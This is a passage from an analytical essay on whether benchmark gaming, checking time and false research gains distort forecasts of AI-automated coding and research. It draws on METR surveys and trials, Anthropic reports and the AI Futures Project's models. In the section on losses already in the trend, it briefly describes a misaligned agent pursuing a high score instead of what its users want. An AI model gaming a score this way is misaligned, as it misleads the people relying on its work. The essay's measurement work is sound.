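Benchmark averages can also hide unreliable performance. If a model has a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each try and its mistakes are random, it will get the question right five times in a row only 86% of the time. Its average score is still accurate, but a user who needs the right answer every time has to check much more often than it suggests.

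Coding agents are inconsistent on some tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR (2026) warns that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, particularly when reliability is critical or results are hard to verify.

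Ignoring the need for high reliability seems to inflate estimates of how long a task AI can complete more than estimates of how fast that length is growing. In the original time-horizon paper, the tasks that models completed 80% of the time were about a fifth as long as those they completed 50% of the time, and both lengths grew at similar rates. By early 2026, METR's estimates for the best public models were about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%, a ratio of eight, but the margins of error are too wide to tell whether the gap has grown. METR expects a similar trend at still higher success rates, but has too few suitable tasks to measure a 99% horizon accurately.

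### Do revenue and coding uplift agree?

Daniel Kokotajlo got nearly the same arrival date for the Automated Coder from the AI Futures Project's three forecasting methods, which are based on time horizons, revenue and coding uplift. If benchmark scores had greatly distorted the time-horizon forecast, the other two might have given different dates. The agreement is therefore some evidence against a large error, but it is weaker evidence if the methods share sources of error.

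| Method | Main data | What Kokotajlo had to judge | Use of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR's task results | The horizon an Automated Coder needs | Direct |
| Revenue | Annual revenue of the leading AI company | Future growth and the revenue that corresponds to an Automated Coder | Relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Coding uplift | Staff surveys and METR's uplift study | Today's uplift, its doubling time and the uplift at the milestone | Uses Anthropic's index to adjust the trend |

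Revenue provides a rough check on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and if benchmark gains had become much less useful to customers, it should have grown less per point. But revenue can also grow because more people learn to use existing models, and it is a poor measure of skills that few customers pay for, such as choosing good experiments.

A steady error in the index does not change the date the revenue method gives. If the index rises by 15 points a year when 12 would be accurate, revenue still grows tenfold a year, and a forecaster who extends both trends gets the same date with either figure. The date changes only if the exaggeration becomes larger or smaller than it was in the past.

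The threshold matters more. The project expects AI revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year, so if the true threshold were ten times what Kokotajlo assumed, the milestone would arrive 14 to 17 months later. No company has built an Automated Coder, so there is no observed revenue figure to use instead.

Kokotajlo says he guessed the inputs before calculating the dates, which makes the agreement more informative than if he had adjusted the inputs until the dates matched. But his views about AI progress influenced all three thresholds, and someone who expects an Automated Coder soon may set all three low. A better test would be to have three forecasters each handle one method without knowing the others' inputs.

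Kokotajlo's fourth comparison is between real events and the AI 2027 scenario. He and his colleagues estimate that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. This method doesn't need a revenue or uplift threshold, but it starts from a timeline that Kokotajlo helped write.

Benchmark inflation can even make a forecast later. The AI Futures Project's correction for Mythos Preview lengthened the doubling time of coding uplift minus 1 from about two months to 3.5. This correction relied on the model's large lead on Anthropic's index. If the lead was only the one or two months found in *How good is Mythos?*, the same correction would give a doubling time of 2.2 to 2.5 months and an earlier date. Kokotajlo's own figure of 5 months is longer than any of these.

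## Do speedups measured inside AI companies already include these losses?

Suppose researchers with AI agents deliver twice as much useful work in a week as they would without them, while spending a fifth of that week checking the agents' work. The 2x speedup already reflects the time spent checking. A forecaster who cuts the speedup by a fifth to account for checking gets 1.6x and counts the same loss twice.

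False gains are harder to account for because people often find them only after the speedup has been measured. At a speedup of 2x, half of a week's output exists only because of AI. If people discover a month later that a tenth of that half is false, the real speedup was 1.9x. Staff without AI also make mistakes, so a discount should cover only the additional false results.

How much to discount a measured speedup therefore depends on what people measured:

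| Measurement | Reflects time spent checking? | Leaves out low-value work? | Leaves out false gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per person | Yes | No | No |
| How much longer the current tasks would take without AI | Only if people remember to count it | No | No |
| Time needed to finish randomly assigned tasks | Yes | Mostly | Only those found before the task ends |
| Value of the work delivered | Yes | Yes | Only those already found |
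| Rate at which a company's AI models improve | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless they also raise benchmark scores |

Code output reflects checking time because people who spend an afternoon reviewing write less code that day.

### What employees report

Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Claude Mythos Preview made them, compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. Anthropic considered this consistent with its own experience, but estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. It also estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large.

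That estimate implies a very weak link between productivity and progress. If progress rises as a fixed power of uplift and doubles at 40x, the exponent is about 0.19, and an uplift of 4x makes progress only 1.3x faster. Greenblatt's conversion gives 1.75x for the same uplift. Anthropic attributes the gap between 4x and its figure for progress to the compute needed to test promising ideas at scale, so the gap is not mainly a discount for false gains. Forecasting models already include this compute limit separately.

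The 4x itself may be too high. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of an earlier staff survey from Anthropic's February risk report, and pointed out that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

METR also ran its own survey, which measured speed and value separately. Between February and April 2026, 349 technical workers answered, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. One question was about the change in how long their tasks took, and three were about value. For example, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them.

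The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. METR had expected speed to be higher than value because AI makes some unimportant tasks so quick that people do them anyway, such as building an interactive dashboard for data they could have read in a table. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed when they answered the company's survey. If additional speed translated into additional value at the same rate as in METR's sample, Anthropic's 4x would mean a value uplift of about 1.6x to 2.5x.

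Even the value figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported at least 10x on two or more value questions. Two had made their work public, and METR was confident that both had overstated its value. Two others made claims that did not match METR's impression of what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, possibly because they knew about earlier studies in which people had overestimated their speedup. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample was also far from random.

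Respondents to METR's survey put their value uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. Uplift minus 1 therefore doubled about every seven months in the first year, and their forecast for the second year implies a doubling time of about 20 months. Anthropic's surveys implied a doubling time of about two months, and Kokotajlo uses five. METR's figures rely on memory and guesswork, but they suggest that growth in speed may exaggerate growth in value. Kokotajlo argues that a constant bias leaves the doubling time unchanged, but the bias grows if each new model makes more low-value tasks quick enough to be worth doing.

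Greenblatt's estimates need less adjustment, because serial labor acceleration in principle already allows for review time and useless output. At Redwood Research in April 2026, he put research engineering alone at 1.75x, slightly above his 1.55x for the company's labor as a whole. He had little confidence in either number, but thought that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about it would also give a figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. The 1.55x and his later private estimate of 1.7x are too imprecise to calculate a growth rate from. A forecaster using them should subtract only losses that Greenblatt did not know about.

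### Timing tasks with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure speedup without relying on people's impressions. In early 2025, METR had 16 open-source developers work on real tasks from their own projects and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The time recorded for each task included any spent correcting or discarding AI's work. AI made the developers about 20% slower, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

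An error this large is a strong reason to distrust surveys, but the trial provides little evidence about today's speedup because the developers used much weaker models and many had little experience with AI tools.

METR's later trial, which produced the range of 1.04x to 1.2x, had trouble recruiting developers who no longer wanted to work without AI, even though it paid $50 an hour and let them choose their tasks. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of participants also held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed the work for which AI was probably most useful.

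A small amount of missing work can make a large difference. Suppose that AI makes the tasks in the trial 1.1x faster, but that developers withhold tasks that would take up a fifth of their time without AI, and that AI makes those five times as fast. Their overall speedup is

1 / (0.8 / 1.1 + 0.2 / 5) = 1.3x

These inputs are invented, but they show how a trial can count checking time correctly and still understate the uplift. Discounting the result again for checking would make the error worse. Defects found after a task is finished are different, because a trial that measures only completion time leaves them out.

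### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026, Kwa tried to infer researcher uplift from Anthropic's code output. The company had reported that contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps only with coding, the standard formula gives an uplift of about 2.8x.

That formula fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, such as planning and interpretation, at 1. Kwa also tried a more general formula in which this elasticity, σ, can vary. A low σ means that more code helps little without more of the other work.

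| σ | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift barely changes with σ because two effects almost cancel. With a low σ, researchers move their time out of coding, so they could merge 8 times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which frees many hours for other work. With a high σ, researchers code almost all day, so a much smaller speedup per hour of coding would produce the same output. Kwa considers a σ below 0.5 implausible because it would mean Anthropic's researchers hardly code any more.

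The cancellation is partly luck, because it works best when code output has risen about 7.4-fold. At a fourfold increase, the uplift ranges from 1.87x to 2.14x as σ goes from 2 to 0.5. The share of time spent coding before AI matters more. With 8 times as much code, the uplift is 1.9x if that share was 30% instead of half, and 4.3x if it was 70%.

Kwa gives three plausible reasons why the true uplift might be lower, one of which is verbosity. Dividing code output by 1.83, the estimate of extra length from METR's early-2025 trial, brings the uplift close to 2x. Kwa calls that estimate sketchy because it comes from only ten developers and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.22 to 2.57.

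Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates the count by more than about a factor of two. Code output was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. AI already wrote most of the code when the figure was 2.5, and newer Claude models do not seem much wordier.

Some of the additional code may also be barely useful. Kwa has seen METR staff diagram every dependency in a project, and redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Nobody would have written the code for either task by hand. It must have some value, because people choose to spend time on it. But if AI makes such code 25 times as fast to write, code that would take an hour by hand needs to be only a twenty-fifth as valuable as an hour of core code to be worth producing. Much of the eightfold increase could therefore be code that adds little to research.

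Researchers may also spend too much of their time coding with agents, because it can be more fun than planning an experiment or reading results. The formulas assume that people divide their hours in whatever way helps research most. Kwa expects the loss from misallocated time to grow as uplift rises, and the loss from verbosity to stay closer to a constant factor. In a forecast, verbosity would lower today's uplift, and misallocated time could also slow uplift's growth.

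The next table applies several corrections to the basic formula, with half of researchers' time spent coding before AI.

| Correction | Increase in useful code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8x | 2.8x |
| Verbosity of 1.22 | 6.6x | 2.6x |
| Verbosity of 1.83 | 4.4x | 2.1x |
| Verbosity of 2.57 | 3.1x | 1.8x |
| Nate Rush's guess for verbosity and low-value code together | 2.5x | 1.6x |

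Rush, who commented on a draft of Kwa's note, gave more weight to these problems. He reasoned that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic produces roughly 2.5 times as much real code as before. That would put researcher uplift at about 1.6x, close to Greenblatt's guess. Rush also objected to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single metric.

The uplift would be below 2x only if Anthropic's useful code had increased less than fourfold, which would mean that more than half of the code it now merges is padding or waste. Kwa considers this unlikely and gives a central estimate of about 2.5x. AI may also help with work other than coding. If it makes that work 1.3 times as productive, the uncorrected figure rises from 2.8x to 3.2x.

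None of these corrections covers false research results. A short, useful, bug-free script can still report a gain that was only luck, and the script counts towards the eightfold increase whether or not the gain is real. A forecaster who starts from Kwa's 2.8x can therefore subtract false gains as well as low-value code, but should not subtract the time people spend reviewing.

### Early breakthroughs that shrank

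Soon after Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic, people there claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contributions were all real, but smaller than first thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it less clear who deserved the credit.

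These improvements lasted, so they were not false gains in the sense used here. Suppose a researcher has an idea that makes training 5% more efficient and an agent does all the work of testing it. If the company credits the agent with the researcher's judgment, it overestimates the agent but still keeps the 5% gain. In the AI Futures Model, that mistake would inflate estimates of AI's research taste more than estimates of coding uplift.

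Anthropic gives no figures for how many claims it examined or how much they shrank. It followed up only claims of success, so it would not have found contributions that people had underrated. It also says estimates of a contribution's size generally become more accurate with time, so estimates for human discoveries may shrink as well.

Anthropic's examples of everyday failures are closer to the losses at issue. One employee asked Mythos Preview for a technical tutorial and found four factual errors in it, some of them after asking the model to check the facts. In the same session, the model reported that a training run had processed all its planned data, because it had mistaken the target for the amount completed. The model could correct its errors when the employee questioned them, but it had not checked its statements before writing them.

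Only one of eighteen employees surveyed thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Respondents said its weaknesses included verification and judging what the evidence supports. Outside testers found that it rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished research task, but judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

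A newer model, Claude Opus 5, had almost the opposite problem. Before its release in July 2026, Anthropic gave an early version 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design project. In two attempts, the model got stuck in loops of checking its own work. One attempt produced 17 of the 30 requested designs, unranked, and the other produced none. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 on the same task. The task was in biology, and three runs do not establish a pattern, but they show that checking can slow research even when no person does it. This loss would show up in a measure of finished work but not in a measure of how busy the agents were.

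The Opus 5 card combines estimates of productivity with indicators of usage and output. Anthropic concluded that AI was meaningfully speeding up its work but had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The speedup came mainly from engineering, with less from research judgment, and did not change suddenly when Opus 5 arrived. In September, Anthropic again reported in the Mythos 5.1 card that AI had not caused a sustained doubling.

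Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disputes the new card's section on automated research under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the model helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A speedup factor isn't meaningful for a job that people would never have started without AI, though an employee can still judge how valuable the migration was.

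### An outside assessment

Adopting a false improvement doesn't make a company's next model better, and time spent on checking delays that model. The rate at which the company's models improve should therefore reflect both losses, even if no one has noticed them.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is unusually well informed, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

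METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this was based on scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

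If AI accounts for 80% of the additional speed, it makes progress about 1.7x faster on its own. That is less than a doubling, so METR's central estimate does not contradict Anthropic's conclusion. But it is close to a doubling, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

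The 1.7x would imply a serial labor acceleration of about 3.8x under Greenblatt's conversion, far above his own guesses. AI assistance may have become much more useful since the spring, or the index may overstate the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, which would put AI's contribution at about 1.3x for progress and 2x for labor. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

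The short period is another weakness. If Mythos Preview's lead of about five months over Anthropic's old trend came from a single jump, that jump alone would make one year's progress look 1.4 times as fast, even if later models improved at the old rate.

Forecasters have less reason to subtract checking costs or false research results from this measurement than from any of the others. It may still need a correction for benchmark inflation. It also mainly covers tasks with clear answers, on which agents produce fewer false gains than on open-ended research.

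### Losses that are already in the trend

Brendan Halstead, the AI Futures Project forecaster who named "epistemics and alignment" as a possible bottleneck for the Automated Coder, makes a similar argument about coding uplift. An agent with poor epistemics draws conclusions its evidence does not support, and a misaligned one may pursue a high score instead of what its users want. In his view, both problems have already reduced the measured uplift, so subtracting them from the trend would count them twice.

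The argument works only if uplift surveys measure something close to value. Employees who forget the hours they spend on corrections, or never discover a false result, report an uplift that doesn't subtract those losses.

Halstead's qualification, that the trend could slow if reliability lags behind technical ability, can be put into numbers. Suppose that technical ability doubles every 4 months and reliability every 12, and that usefulness is

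usefulness = 1 / (1 / ability + 1 / reliability)

Ability starts at 1 and reliability at 4, so the agents are already 20% less useful than they would be with perfect reliability.

| Time | Ability | Reliability | Usefulness | Lost to poor reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 1 year | 8 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 years | 64 | 16 | 12.8 | 80% |
| 3 years | 512 | 32 | 30 | 94% |

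Usefulness grows fivefold in the first year, 3.2-fold in the second and 2.4-fold in the third. A forecaster who measured usefulness during the first year would have included the full loss at that time, but would still expect it to reach 20 in the second year instead of 12.8. These numbers are invented, and reliability could instead improve faster than ability. Past data can therefore justify leaving out a separate discount for losses that have already occurred, but they cannot show that losses will keep growing at the same pace.

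### Measuring the losses directly

Several proposed measurements would let forecasters separate the gross speedup from the net one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 metrics for companies, governments and independent researchers to track, two of which are especially useful for this purpose.

Companies could use automated time-tracking software to record how researchers divide their time, including how many hours they spend overseeing AI. They could also report the share of AI-generated outputs, such as code and experimental analyses, that turn out to have defects, with a separate figure for each level of oversight.

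Suppose a research team completes 40 units of work in a 40-hour week without AI and 100 units with it. Time tracking shows that the team now spends 10 hours a week checking, and a later review finds that 12% of the output was defective.

| Measure | Calculation | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Speed while producing | 100 units in 30 hours, instead of 30 | 3.3x |
| Output per week | 100 units in 40 hours, instead of 40 | 2.5x |
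| Output per week without defects | 88 units in 40 hours, instead of 40 | 2.2x |

A forecaster who started from 3.3x would have to subtract both losses, while one who started from 2.5x would have to subtract only the defects. The calculation assumes that the team's work without AI had no defects. If it had any, the company would need to remove those from the comparison too.

Separate defect rates for each level of oversight would also show how much checking reduces defects. If 5% of outputs have defects after careful review and 15% do without it, the company can weigh that difference against the hours review takes. The comparison would be misleading if people mainly reviewed the riskiest work, because careful review might then seem to cause defects. Choosing at random which outputs get careful review would avoid this problem.

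Chan and colleagues expect the defect metric to take the most effort, because a company would have to label AI-generated work and follow it over time. Two of their other proposals, staff surveys and trials that compare people, AI and mixed teams, would take less effort or build on existing methods. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the value their colleagues produce. Its own survey asked what share of a month's salary people would give up to keep their AI tools, and the median answer was 29%. METR also suggests a stricter version of this question, in which researchers would take the tools away from some participants for a month to give people a reason to answer carefully.

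Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Anthropic says it publishes little about its internal measures because of competition. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share sensitive metrics only with outside auditors or governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. METR's work at Anthropic was an early version of this arrangement. It gave the public an estimate of the overall acceleration but little of the evidence behind it.

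## How large must the discount be to move the forecast dates?

No forecasting group has published dates that include a Goodhart discount. Unless credited to someone else, the delays below are new calculations using the groups' published formulas. In these formulas, a discount on today's speedup usually delays the forecast dates by months, while a low ceiling can delay them by years.

### Level, growth rate and ceiling

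In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the Automated Coder by extrapolating coding uplift. With Kokotajlo's median inputs, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19 and doubles every 5 months:

5 × log₂(19 / 1) = 21 months

Uplift minus 1 is the gain from AI. The next table applies discounts to its level, its growth rate and its ceiling.

| Discount | Changed input | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
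|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 21 | May 2028 |
| Level | Uplift today is 1.5x | 26 | October 2028 |
| Level | Uplift today is 1.25x | 31 | March 2029 |
| Growth rate | Gain doubles every 7.5 months | 32 | April 2029 |
| Level and growth rate | 1.5x and 7.5 months | 39 | November 2029 |
| Ceiling | Uplift can never reach 20x | no limit | never |

Halving today's gain delays the milestone by one doubling time, whatever the starting point. For uplift to fall from 2x to 1.5x, a quarter of what programmers produce with AI would have to be worthless. If a tenth is worthless, uplift falls to 1.8x and the delay is only 1.6 months. The starting estimate matters far more, since the published range of 1.04x to 4x puts the milestone between 13 and 44 months away.

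If the real gain grows more slowly than the apparent gain, the share lost increases over time. Suppose the apparent gain keeps doubling every 5 months, but the real share of it halves every 15 months. The real gain then doubles every 7.5 months, because 1/5 − 1/15 = 1/7.5. By the time real uplift reached 20x, programmers would appear to be working about 84 times as fast, and more than three quarters of the apparent gain would be false or lost to checking. A delay of 11 months therefore requires losses much larger than any that could go unnoticed at today's 2x uplift.

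A ceiling has almost no effect until uplift gets close to it. If coding becomes *G* times as fast, but people need a fraction *c* of the original time to check the result, the net uplift is 1 / (1/G + c), which cannot exceed 1/c. The next table assumes that net uplift is 2x today and that the gain in coding speed doubles every 5 months.

| Checking time, as a share of the original work | Ceiling | Delay |
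|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100x | 1 month |
| 2% | 50x | 3 months |
| 3% | 33x | 6 months |
| 4% | 25x | 11 months |
| 5% | 20x | the milestone never arrives |

Increasing checking time from 4% to 5% of the original time changes the forecast more than increasing it from zero to 4%, and surveys of today's uplift could not distinguish these cases. At an uplift of 2x, checking that takes 5% of the original time takes up a tenth of the working week.

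However, "never" applies to the 20x threshold, and the Automated Coder is defined by whether a company would rather lose its programmers or its AI, not by uplift. A company whose careful review limited uplift to 15x might still prefer unreviewed agents to programmers without AI. The right threshold would then be below 20x, and the company would reach the milestone despite the ceiling. A forecaster who adds a ceiling therefore also has to reconsider the threshold.

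### The same losses in a slower model

In Thomas Kwa's model at METR, uplift is 1 / (1 − *f*), where *f* is the automated share of AI research, so the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) is *f* / (1 − *f*). The gain is proportional to effective compute raised to the power *v*.

Suppose a forecaster lowers today's automated share from 0.5 to 0.33:

1. Uplift falls from 2x to 1.5x, so the gain falls by half.
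2. In the middle of Kwa's range, 1/v is 2.85. To double the gain again, effective compute must grow by a factor of 2^2.85, or about 7.2.
3. Effective compute starts out growing 13-fold a year, so this takes ln 7.2 / ln 13 = 0.77 years, or about nine months.

Kwa's model at its starting growth rates is therefore equivalent to the uplift formula with a doubling time of nine months instead of five. This comparison leaves out feedback, which would lengthen the delay somewhat because a lower automated share also slows the research that raises effective compute.

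In Kwa's model, a constant share of false gains in software progress produces a lag that eventually stops growing. If a fifth of current progress is false, software efficiency grows 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. But improvements become harder to find as software gets better, so a company that has made less progress has easier ones left. With β at 0.65, the middle of Kwa's range, software ends up at 0.8^(1/0.65), or 71%, of the level it would otherwise have reached. The company then stays roughly three months behind, provided its research effort keeps growing at the same pace. Extending the 3.6-fold rate all the way to 99% automation would give a longer delay, about ten months, because it leaves out the easier improvements.

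If a forecaster estimates *v* by comparing past automation with the same inflated measure of software progress, the exaggeration appears on both sides and cancels out, so the loss may not affect the forecast.

Kwa tested how the date of 99% automation depends on each input. Slow automation alone pushes the median to 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6, the value at which effective compute has to grow 37-fold to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. Rapidly diminishing returns, with β at 0.9, still give a date around 2034. Kwa concludes that 1/v and β would both have to be high for 99% automation to come after 2036. These dates are later than the starting growth rates alone would suggest, partly because the full simulation includes slower compute growth after 2029.

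A Goodhart discount could explain the slow automation. To raise 1/v from 2.85 to 3.6, the real share of the apparent gain would have to halve about every 3.7 years, leaving only about 15% of the gain real by 2036. The discount has no obvious effect on β, which describes how hard real improvements are to find.

The next table shows how large each discount must be to delay the milestone by one year.

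| Discount | Uplift formula, Automated Coder | Kwa's model, 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Uplift today is 1.19x instead of 2x | Uplift today is 1.24x instead of 1.6x |
| Growth rate | Gain doubles every 7.8 months instead of 5 | Gain doubles every 10.9 months instead of 9.2 |
| Ceiling | 24x, or checking that takes 4.2% of the original time | 170x, or checking that takes 0.6% |

Kwa's model is more sensitive to all three because its automation spreads more slowly and its milestone is more demanding. At 99% automation only 1% of the work remains, so the milestone becomes unreachable if checking takes as little as 1% of the original time.

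For comparison, applying Nate Rush's guess about wordy and low-value code would lower the estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic from 2.8x to 1.6x. That would remove two thirds of the gain and delay the forecast date by about 8 months in the uplift formula and 15 months in Kwa's model.

### Direct effects and changed beliefs

Suppose half of a fourfold serial labor acceleration turns out to be illusory. Ryan Greenblatt's conversion at Redwood Research then gives:

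| Serial labor acceleration | Research speed | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 4^0.55 = 2.14x | 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3 = 1.76x |
| 2x | 2^0.55 = 1.46x | 2/3 × 1.46 + 1/3 = 1.31x |

The multiplier falls by a quarter, but AI's contribution to the pace falls by 60%, from 0.76 to 0.31. A milestone that would take four years without AI would take about 27 months at the higher multiplier and 37 at the lower one. This estimate assumes a constant multiplier and ignores diminishing returns. With a labor exponent of 0.3, which Greenblatt also finds somewhat plausible, halving the acceleration would lower the multiplier from 1.34x to 1.15x. With an exponent of 0.7, it would fall from 2.09x to 1.42x.

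The discount would change Greenblatt's own forecast much more, because he also treats uplift as evidence of how capable today's systems are. Raising his estimate of Anthropic's labor acceleration from 1.55x to 4x would shorten his median time to the Automated Coder from 4 years to 1.3 years, and his median time to AI that matches people at AI research from 5 years to 2.5 years.

Going from 1.55x to 4x takes about 2.4 doublings of the gain. If the change in Greenblatt's Automated Coder forecast is spread evenly over them, each halving of the gain shifts the forecast by about 13 months, compared with five months in the uplift formula and nine in Kwa's model. The three figures use different kinds of uplift, so they are not strictly comparable, but they give a rough range for how far a level discount moves a forecast date.

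### The forecasts for 2027

Most of these inputs predate METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that assessment in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts less than three months after the previous update. They calculate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November, even with its most aggressive set of inputs.

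All the forecasters in the group now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (one that could replace even the best human researchers) in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

The group used several methods, and each is exposed to different losses:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Loss that could distort it |
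|---|---|---|
| Extending the recent pace of progress in research taste | July or September 2027 | Inflated benchmark scores |
| Extending labor uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 | Exaggeration, forgotten checking time and undetected false results |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Automated tasks that still need human checks |
| Extending the growth in research uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Errors in the index or in past uplift |
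| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x acceleration in November | February 2027 | Errors in the 1.7x |

The first method uses METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but an alternative analysis gave 1.4. If 1.4 is right and the group's estimate of current research taste is unchanged, the remaining time is 1.9/1.4, or 1.36, times as long. The July 2027 date then moves to October 2027, and the September date moves to around the end of the year. Lowering the estimate of current research taste too would delay both dates further.

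Discounting last year's uplift while accepting this year's measurement would move the forecast date earlier. In the fourth method, Lifland and colleagues get December 2027 for the milestone if staff reports of past uplift are accurate. If AI had not meaningfully accelerated research a year earlier, the date moves five months earlier, to July 2027, because all of today's acceleration must then have appeared within 12 months. To move the date later, a discount must apply to present uplift at least as much as to past uplift.

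The same problem affects the filtered model differently. When the group also required a 1.2x acceleration in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because the 1.2x implied slower growth between May and November than most of the simulations had. A constant loss throughout the year would matter less than an error in only one of those months.

### What has moved the dates before

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model changed the forecast by more than most of the discounts above. With median inputs, the AI 2027 version based on time horizons had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, or September 2028 if time horizons grew at a constant exponential rate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* moved the date to December 2031 and divides the five-year difference from the earlier date among four causes:

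| Cause | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Revised inputs, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Treating experiment compute as a limit on research | 1 year |

The developers were not correcting for metric gaming or checking costs, although the two years in the first row look like a Goodhart discount. Part of the change concerns diminishing returns. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for as long as the speedup lasted. In the new model, the extra progress also uses up the easier improvements. With β at 0.5, the benefit of a single doubling in research effort fades as software approaches four times the level it would otherwise have reached.

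The other part concerns how uplift grows between the present and the milestone. The old model assumed that when effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, was halfway to the milestone, the logarithm of uplift would also be halfway between its starting and final values. If uplift starts at 1.1x and ends at 5x, it is about 2.3x at the midpoint. If the gain (uplift minus 1) instead grows exponentially, as in the later uplift formula, uplift at the midpoint is about 1.6x. The developers attribute half of their reduction in early uplift to fixing a bug in the old calculation and half to replacing its more optimistic curve. They do not say how much of the two years comes from diminishing returns and how much from lower early uplift, so the bug explains at most one year.

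Three months later, the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. The project had switched to METR's new set of tasks and added results from three new models. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the time-horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone moves the date about six months earlier. He lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so his judgment of one model brought the date forward about as much as losing a quarter of programmers' output would delay it.

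A comparison with past predictions avoids some of these judgments. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in AI 2027. If that pace continued, the scenario's 2027 takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. More data later raised the estimate to about 75%. Metrics such as revenue already reflect any false gains and checking costs that held companies back. However, the comparison would not correct for inflated benchmark scores, which could make progress look closer to the scenario than it is.

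### Waiting for checks and paying for them

Checks can delay a result, use up resources, or both. In December 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the effect of several proposed delays on AI development, and its estimates show how much these burdens differ.

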